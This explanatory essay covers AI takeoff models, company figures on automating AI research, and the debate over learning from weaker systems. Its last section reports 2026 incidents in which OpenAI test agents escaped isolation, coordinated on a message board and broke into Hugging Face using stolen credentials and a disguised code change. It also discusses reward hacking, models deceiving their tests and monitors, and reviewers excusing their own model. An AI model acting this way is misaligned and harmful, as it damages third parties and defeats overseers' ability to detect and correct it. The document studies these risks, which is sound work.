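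The last stage is so short because a developer could run a huge number of copies of the system it had just trained, as in Karnofsky's estimate. Davidson assumes that 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. He allows for the work becoming a hundred times harder by the time AI matches people, so a doubling would then take four million years of work. A developer that used a tenth of its training hardware for research could run about 100 million AI researchers. Dividing the work evenly among them gives two weeks for the next doubling, but Davidson says about a month.

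That calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work at once without waiting for anything. But they would have to wait for training runs to finish and for people to build chip factories. Economists often describe such bottlenecks with a formula that combines two inputs. Let *A* be the work AI can do and *H* everything else that research needs. If both start at 1 and matter equally,

output = (½*A*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

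where a lower *ρ* means that one input is a poorer substitute for the other. Davidson uses *ρ* = −0.5, based on the economic settings he considers most similar. In this simple version, a hundred times as much AI work raises output only 3.3 times, and no amount of it can raise output more than fourfold. If AI work has a weight of 90% instead of 50%, the limit is a hundredfold. A great deal therefore depends on how much of the research AI systems can't do.

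Davidson's full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, most of which are educated guesses. Alexander suspects that forecasters adjust such guesses until the predicted dates sound reasonable. Some of Davidson's dates soon looked wrong, such as his guess that investors would start to treat AI as a major priority around 2034, which Alexander considered far too late when he reviewed the report.

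Most parameter changes make the predicted takeoff earlier or later but don't remove the acceleration. Alexander could prevent it by assuming that extra researchers hardly help or that bottlenecks dominate completely. He thought neither assumption matched ordinary economic data, but that data doesn't cover an economy with 100 million researchers that exist only as software.

### When software improves itself

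Companies can improve software much faster than they can build chip factories, so the quickest takeoff would come from software alone. In his summary for a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson guessed that software had produced about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and that full automation might make software progress ten times faster. He named diminishing returns as a possible obstacle.

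Assume that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Let *S* be the capability of the software and *E* all the research effort so far. Define *r* as the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles once. Then *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*, and to double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But software that is twice as capable also does research twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

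length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. These are the results if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | about 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | about 27 years |

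Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If the past relation between training computation and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index holds, that would add about 45 points to the index. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41 points and took three and a half years, with the help of many more chips. Better software alone would repeat that progress in less than two years at *r* = 2, but would take more than two decades at *r* = 0.7.

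Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under 21 months when *r* = 2. Some physical limit would stop the process before then, so the calculation shows whether software progress would speed up but not where it would end.

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1, exactly on the dividing line. They also list other estimates of software progress. If research effort triples every year, those estimates imply the following values:

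| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* | Second doubling, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, initial training only) | 0.4 | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold (largest models, initial training only) | 0.8 | 6.9 months |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 6 months |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 5.5 months |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 4.2 months |

Published data therefore don't settle whether *r* is above or below 1. The growth of research effort is uncertain too. If effort only doubles each year while software efficiency triples, *r* is 1.6. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same software progress implies a lower *r*.

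### Experiments, chips and ceilings

The calculation also assumes that doubling the software's capability doubles the research effort. The increase might be much smaller, because AI research depends on experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. An AI researcher may write the code for an experiment in a minute, but the experiment still occupies thousands of chips for as long as it runs.

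If a doubling of software capability multiplies research effort by only 2^*a*, where *a* is less than 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.5, a six-month doubling would be followed by one of 4.8 months if *a* were 1, but by one of 6.7 months if *a* is ½. Nobody knows how far good ideas can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from how companies respond to the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

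Cunningham and colleagues describe other ways for an acceleration to run out:

- **A neglected part.** If two steps in training use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems make one of them almost free, total efficiency only doubles.
- **A natural ceiling.** Code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most.
- **Dependence on scale.** Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so better software may bring little benefit until companies can afford bigger training runs.
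- **A shortage of data.** Better methods may depend on high-quality training data that AI systems can't easily produce.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This adds a feedback loop that is slower than the one through software, and politics can also slow it. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

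An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become far better at programming, mathematics and improving other AI systems, but improve only slowly at work that is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. The capability gap would then widen fastest in the work that produces the next systems, and human overseers need to understand that work.

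### What the companies measured in 2026

The leading companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

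Claude improved especially fast on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 moments in real projects when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each project turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% figure isn't evidence that Mythos Preview has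 better judgement than the researchers, but the increase from 51% is some evidence that models' judgement is improving.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates AI involvement on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. At the fourth level, AI collaborates under close human direction, and at the fifth it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the fourth level or higher, but none was fully autonomous.

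The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail, and had Claude investigate how staff carried out the tasks. Separate copies of Claude then assigned the levels. The ratings may be sound, but no outsider made them, and a model could misjudge how much human guidance its own work had needed.

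In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would set its own research questions and need less supervision (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

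Figures like these can rise quickly while research speeds up only a little. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times faster. If AI did 95% instantly, research would be 20 times faster, and more of that speedup would come from the last few percentage points than from all the earlier ones. This is a simplification, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. But it helps explain how Anthropic could report such rapid automation and still find, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

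*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures together, because tests of programming skill leave out the choice of research ideas, and difficulties in fitting AI into real work can cancel out gains that appear in tests. It also recommends that companies record how researchers spend their time, how spending is divided between people and computing, and whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research. Safety research may speed up less because its progress is harder to measure.

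### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test of whether progress can sustain its own acceleration. One doubling of software efficiency has historically corresponded to a gain of about 4.5 points on the Capabilities Index. With *r* = 1, progress sustains its acceleration if that gain also roughly doubles research effort, which means each point must increase effort by about 15%.

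They based the actual figure on Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its research staff, in which the median of 130 employees estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, the measured benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's models have since gained about 16 points on the index, and fourfold growth over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point.

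The feedback loops are therefore "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration on their own. At 9% per point, each doubling of software raises research effort by a little under half. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, a doubling that took six months would be followed by one that took about eight months, much like the *r* = 0.7 row in the earlier table.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which strengthens this conclusion. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would come to about 4% a point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examines an Anthropic risk report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, also cites METR's own research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

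Two other considerations weaken the conclusion. First, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the last doubling in output, from two to four times, came over only four points, the current rate would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on *r*. With the highest estimate of software progress in the table above, *r* is 2.1, and 9% a point would slightly exceed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

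METR adds in its review that Anthropic's argument does not account for possible substantial acceleration before full automation. This matters for feedback because a company could reassure itself that people still direct all its research, even when that research moves too fast for them to check properly.

### Forecasts

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem produces increasing waste and repetition. Anthropic is less confident of a slowdown. It describes a future in which the trend stalls, but considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off.

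In August 2025 METR published a survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute would become three times faster by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

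Clark's forecast and the survey are about different events. A system that can build its successor might still not make progress three times faster, for example if it had to wait for chips or if each successor took more work than the last. Clark also works for a company that is trying to automate its research, so he has better information than most forecasters but is hardly neutral.

The philosopher William MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to fit three to five years of progress into one, and sees a 10% to 20% chance of much more. At recent rates, three to five years of progress would add roughly 45 to 75 points to the Capabilities Index. Even the lower figure exceeds the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Overseers would have a year to adjust to a change at least that large. That is far longer than a takeoff of days would allow, but a company might now spend as long testing and revising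 a single set of safeguards.

These forecasts mostly extrapolate from current methods. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that a new paradigm could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Davidson acknowledges that his model largely leaves this out. If somebody found a method that learned much more from the same computing power, estimates of the effective compute needed for full automation would no longer apply. The new method could also run immediately in data centres that companies had already built for language models.

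Anthropic points out that ideas on this scale are rare. The few that changed the field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, were years apart, and most progress in between came from many small improvements. Christiano's argument gives another reason for doubt, since early versions of a better method should be worth money and attract competitors. But this argument holds only if people recognise an early version as promising. A method that performs badly until its last part is in place might attract no investment, like the company that had not thought of selling its products.

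Gradual automation might lead to a jump. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems built to improve benchmark scores could discover methods that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use, which would quickly spread narrow progress to other kinds of work. On the evidence of 2026, the gap is more likely to widen over years, at an increasing rate, than to open in days. That evidence is a much weaker guide to what would happen after such a discovery, because every estimate of *r* comes from existing methods.

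## The dispute over whether gradual progress gives usable feedback

If the gap widens over years, people will see many AI systems fail before any could overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that those failures won't teach people enough. As Lawfare explains, the book is about a future system that would be "smarter than humanity collectively", not any current one.

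### The one-shot argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Everything people learn about keeping AI under control, they learn from systems too weak to take over the world.
2. Someone eventually builds a system strong enough to take over.
3. If that system's aims conflict with human needs, it takes over, and nobody can undo the result.
4. Methods that worked on the weaker systems will probably fail on this one.

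The first three premises imply only that people must get the dangerous system right on the first attempt. People sometimes succeed at things on the first attempt, so the prediction of disaster also depends on the fourth premise. MIRI's leaders are confident of that premise. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He didn't claim there that any of the difficulties would defeat human science if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In May 2026 he restated the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), drawing several of his examples from engineering.

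NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Nobody could go and repair it, but its designers had made it able to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but its tests on Earth hadn't reproduced 11 months of weightlessness.

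Viking's engineers lost the ability to make corrections, and Mars Observer's engineers had tested under the wrong conditions. Yudkowsky expects both problems with superintelligence. His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War and Germany got past in 1940. France had learned from one war and had no second chance in the next. But one commenter points out that Germany's invasion was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but we can't infer from it how likely failure is.

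### Collier's objection and the replies

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objects that people will have more than one chance if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the book's argument works only if today's systems are so unlike the dangerous one that studying them teaches nothing. That would require a sudden takeoff, which she says the book barely defends. She also notes that developers have already made some failures rare. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, sent a journalist angry, jealous messages. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and hardly ever behaved like that.

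Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier* that the argument doesn't need a sudden takeoff. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a great deal about using them, but everyone still dies if they miss. Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AI systems would be valuable. He thinks it would let people practice on easier problems but would not give them a second attempt at the one that matters.

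The asteroid comparison is imperfect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that an asteroid sets a deadline, and with earlier warning people could watch the first mission miss and send another. But a hostile superintelligence would prevent the next attempt, however early people had started.

Collier answered that Harms had assumed too much about what a superintelligence could do, since whether a system can take over the world depends on conditions in the world as well as the system's abilities. For example, biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could engineer the organisms described in takeover stories without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI systems outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity on their own. What happens in that range would depend on how people respond.

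The two sides also disagree about the book's story, in which an AI called Sable thinks for 16 hours and develops a way of reasoning that its monitors can't follow. Collier calls this a radical break with earlier systems. A defender of the book says Sable merely has more of the abilities that current models have. Collier asks why the lessons from those models wouldn't help contain it. The defender replies that a monitor trained on one way of thinking can miss the same thought in another form.

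By the end of the exchange, Harms had agreed that the book doesn't prove that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. Collier had said she would accept a weaker claim, that the chance is unacceptably high. They still disagree about how much earlier work would help and how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over.

### Whether lessons carry over

Slow progress isn't enough to make lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but the general's behaviour while he is too weak to win is poor evidence of what he will do once he is strong enough. Conversely, a system could become much more capable overnight and still be safe if the previous day's safety methods still worked.

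The value of many trials depends on whether a bad system would ever fail one. Suppose developers think it equally likely that their training method produces honest systems or deceptive ones waiting for a chance to take over. They test 20 systems in turn and find nothing wrong. Honest systems always pass, while each deceptive system has some chance of failing.

| Chance that a deceptive system gives itself away | Chance that all 20 would pass | Remaining probability that the method produces deceptive systems |
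|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the developers have learned nothing from 20 clean results and would learn nothing from 2,000. Gradual progress allows more tests, but the tests are informative only if deceptive systems make mistakes.

A moderate gap improves the chances of getting usable feedback. Sam Marks, an AI researcher quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggests that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, in which case developers would see clumsy attempts first. Yudkowsky replies that a system that reasons correctly will know when it is too weak to win. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. Harms adds that weaker systems might not think about taking over at all, since the thought would be useless to them, so the first dangerous system could also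 be the first to scheme. He thinks it is hard to predict whether this will happen.

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from experiments on weaker systems. As several commenters say, the dispute is over whether they can learn enough, and his historical examples can't settle that. For example, some space probes failed despite extensive testing, but many others worked.

### One irrecoverable moment or several

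In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes having one irrecoverable moment from having no chance to learn beforehand. A person who drinks from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison. People rarely worry about this, because past experience with bottled water makes poison very unlikely. The Moon landing was harder, and it worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous flights. Pessimists about AI therefore need a reason why people can't learn enough about AI systems beforehand. Carlsmith thinks a particularly important reason is that the systems might actively work against attempts to learn their motives.

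He ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do, since people could no longer stop them. There are several ways to reach that point:

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | Carlsmith's view of preventing the situation |
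|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Several systems working together | They all try and coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | They seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because blocking their communication isn't enough |
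| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Many attempts add up | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to correct each attempt |

Systems that had never communicated might still act at the same time. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one system's visible rebellion could prompt others to join.

This analysis helps with another objection to the one-shot argument, that no single decisive system may ever exist. A commenter on *Contra Collier* compares AI with genetically enhanced humans who become a little more capable with each generation and acquire more wealth and positions of power, without anyone ever building "the superhuman". Others reply that people could still lose control without noticing when the loss became irreversible. Dependence on AI might already make it costly to turn back. Some people on that page argue that a halt would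 hurt the economy because so much of the stock market's value comes from AI.

There may also be more than one critical try. Developers who got the first dangerous system right could go on to build a stronger one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that the risk must then fall quickly with each attempt. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 with one system, 1/3 with the next, then 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving through the system with risk 1/*N* is

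1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*,

which shrinks towards zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half. Steady improvement in safety may therefore be too slow even if every system is safer than the last.

### Testing, rewinding and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for learning from failures while AI systems are near human level. It is named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The plan covers early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields, so it assumes a moderate capability gap.

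Developers would train a model to be helpful and honest, then examine it with several largely independent methods, such as inspecting its internal workings or putting it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, then retrain the model from an earlier stage with a changed procedure. They would repeat this until the warnings stopped, and keep monitoring the model after release.

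In a small early example, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were getting credit for programming tasks without doing them properly. Changes to the training partly solved the problem.

The plan requires that known methods can detect any misalignment serious enough to cause irrecoverable harm, but it doesn't require a theory of why training produces good or bad motives. Anthropic thinks that about half a dozen methods, each implemented well, would be enough for early systems. But it admits that repeated testing could select for models that evade the tests.

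A simple calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a training run produces a sound model and *e* the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If sound models always pass and each attempt is independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

(1 − *p*)*e* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

These are the results if the tests miss only 1% of misaligned models:

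| Chance that a training run produces a sound model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The same tests are therefore reassuring if training usually works, but nearly useless if it hardly ever does. A long series of failed attempts is evidence that the developers are in the bottom row. The calculation leaves out what they learn from those attempts. If they find the real causes of the failures, *p* rises with each attempt, but if they only teach the model to avoid being caught by their tests, *e* rises.

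Anthropic would also ask researchers who know every test to deliberately build misaligned models that might pass. The tests would need work if any of these models passed, but even if none did, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Anthropic expects the approach to become unreliable once systems are substantially superhuman, because they might get around the tests in ways no human had thought of. It hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy systems near human level that can do much of the safety research.

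### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a period when AI systems can do much of the work of making AI safe but can't yet disempower people. Anthropic's plan would help people reach that period with systems they could trust. The harder question is whether people could do enough safety work with those systems before the period ended.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries about a race between two feedback loops, in which AI systems could speed up research into more capable AI while safety research still depended on people, who are few and slow. Carlsmith concedes in a comment that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Progress in safety is harder to measure because developers have no quick test for whether a system would betray people at its first real opportunity.

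Even if AI sped up safety research as much as capabilities research, the safety work might not be finished in time. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away at today's pace of research, while the safety work it requires would take eight years. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the dangerous system arrives in six months and the safety work takes almost ten months. To finish in time, safety research would have to move at 16 times today's pace, or developers would have to hold capabilities back, which Carlsmith considers extremely important.

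Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a further problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine a plan in which AI agents run experiments and gather evidence that each new generation is safe, then take over the research once they outperform people at it. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Many of the research tasks lack clear criteria for success, so people would struggle to find the mistakes. A developer might then release a misaligned system believing it was safe.

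MacAskill is more hopeful. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he complained that it skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He proposed asking whether people can align a system slightly below human level, then whether they and that system can align the next one, and so on. Bensinger took him to mean that, according to the book, current work doesn't matter because existing systems are too different from future ones. Bensinger replied that the book treats current work as insufficient, not irrelevant. He also doubted that weak AI systems could help much, since he thinks a system too limited to notice that its aims conflict with human ones is probably too limited to solve alignment.

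MacAskill answered that if the question is whether the work would be sufficient, those who are so confident it wouldn't be have to explain why. The work would include contributions from AI systems and anything people did with extra time. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10% and supports many partial measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

MacAskill is right that "insufficient" doesn't justify near-certainty of disaster, but his own proposal assumes that each system can help align the next, which Bowkis and colleagues give reason to doubt. Bensinger's point about weak systems isn't decisive either. It assumes that a system able to do useful safety research would also be able to notice a conflict of aims, but AI systems so far have had very uneven abilities.

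### Six conditions for usable feedback

These disagreements become easier to compare if we follow a failure from the moment it happens to the next system that developers build. It provides usable feedback if:

1. it happens while the harm it can do is limited;
2. somebody notices it;
3. investigators trace it to a cause;
4. developers remove the cause instead of hiding the symptom;
5. the fix still works on more capable systems;
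6. the correction takes little time compared with the time in which capabilities double.

If each of the first five conditions holds for 90% of failures, independently of the others, 59% of failures lead to a lasting fix. If the fifth holds for only 10% and the others stay at 90%, the figure falls below 7%. Even if the first two then always held, it would rise to only about 8%.

A moderate gap helps most by making failures easier to survive. A system that is somewhat better than human experts is less likely to be able to defeat everyone else, so people can probably survive its mistakes. However, many copies or powerful human allies could still make such a system dangerous. People can learn from a limited failure only if one occurs, and it won't occur if the system waits for a better opportunity.

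A moderate gap also makes failures easier to notice, because people can follow more of what the system does. But this may help only a little, since overseers in three of the four simulated oversight games usually lost to opponents 400 Elo points ahead of them.

Researchers can see a fault in an AI system and still not know its cause, even when the system is no cleverer than they are. Sycophantic chatbots, which flatter their users, are an example. Collier says they do this because flattery keeps people engaged and earns money, but a MIRI employee objected that nobody has established this. The leading explanation among safety researchers is that training on human approval rewards flattery. But in a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, choosing answers that scored higher on a model of human preferences increased only one of three kinds of sycophancy. Models were also quite sycophantic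 before training by trial and error began.

Developers may also hide a failure instead of fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users found that asking for forbidden content in Portuguese helped get around this training, because the models still had the knowledge. A narrower gap would make such a superficial fix easier to expose, but it wouldn't give a company a reason to look for a better one.

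Sometimes people know the cause of a potential disaster but decide that removing it is too expensive. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in classified reports how Chernobyl-type reactors could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought a technical fix was too expensive, so they told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control system didn't display the value operators needed to follow this instruction. The feedback failed to prevent the disaster even though no capability gap was involved.

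The fifth condition depends more on the difference between one system and the next than on the gap between systems and people. Small steps help because developers can check each fix on a slightly stronger system before they rely on it. They can't check fixes this way for the step from a system that couldn't take over to one that could, because that step changes what the system stands to gain from misbehaving. Even when the gap between systems and people is moderate, alignment may or may not carry over to stronger systems. According to *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, easy alignment probably keeps people safe if it carries over, but leaves them with a big risk of dying if it doesn't.

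Nor does it help with the sixth condition, which depends on how fast the gap is growing. Let *D* be the time from a failure to its correction and *T* the time in which capabilities double on some measure, such as time horizon. During the correction, the newest systems improve by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*).

| Time needed for the correction | Capabilities double every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
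|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The middle column is close to recent estimates for time horizons. At that rate, a fix that takes a month would arrive while the newest systems were still much like the one that failed. A fix that takes a year would arrive after three doublings, and developers would have to check whether it still applied. If progress became four times faster, a fix that takes three months would also arrive after three doublings.

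One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that in all his examples, a system went off course faster than anyone could correct it. Viking's controllers lost all ability to correct the lander. The leak in Mars Observer grew for months without anyone detecting it. The Germans advanced faster than France expected, and the French army responded more slowly. On this view, people could improve their chances with AI by correcting failures sooner or by slowing the growth of capabilities. Harms supports policies that slow development. These policies wouldn't make a fix carry over to stronger systems, but they would give developers more time to discover that the fix had failed while the stronger systems were still too weak to take over.

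## What the incidents of 2026 show about noticing and correcting failures

From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies hadn't intended this, and the damage was limited. These cases show how long people took to notice and respond to real failures.

### Six weeks of warnings

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Separate copies of the models, called agents, each used software tools to work on a task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from each other, but they found ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

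METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
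|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team saw one using a message board | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software repository, and staff found that they had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the repository and restricted access |
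| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations, and agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face, then the public |
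| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI had its first warning 46 days before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company now concedes some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

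The repair of 5–6 July held for less than two days. OpenAI had closed the route the agents were using, but it hadn't changed their tendency to look for one. Some of these agents came from a model trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were accessible. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen it in May. As with Chernobyl, part of the failure was that information didn't reach the people who could act on it.

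OpenAI later investigated further and found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. Both findings suggest causes that developers can address by removing broken tasks and no longer rewarding the behaviour.

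### More evidence than people could read

The agents left detailed records, but these were too long for the investigators to read in full. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all.

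The investigators therefore left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These copies made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first copy to review this didn't make the deception clear. A second copy suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

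METR saw no sign that the copies were lying but isn't confident it would have noticed. This is an example of correlated second opinions, since an overseer that runs on the same model may excuse what that model does.

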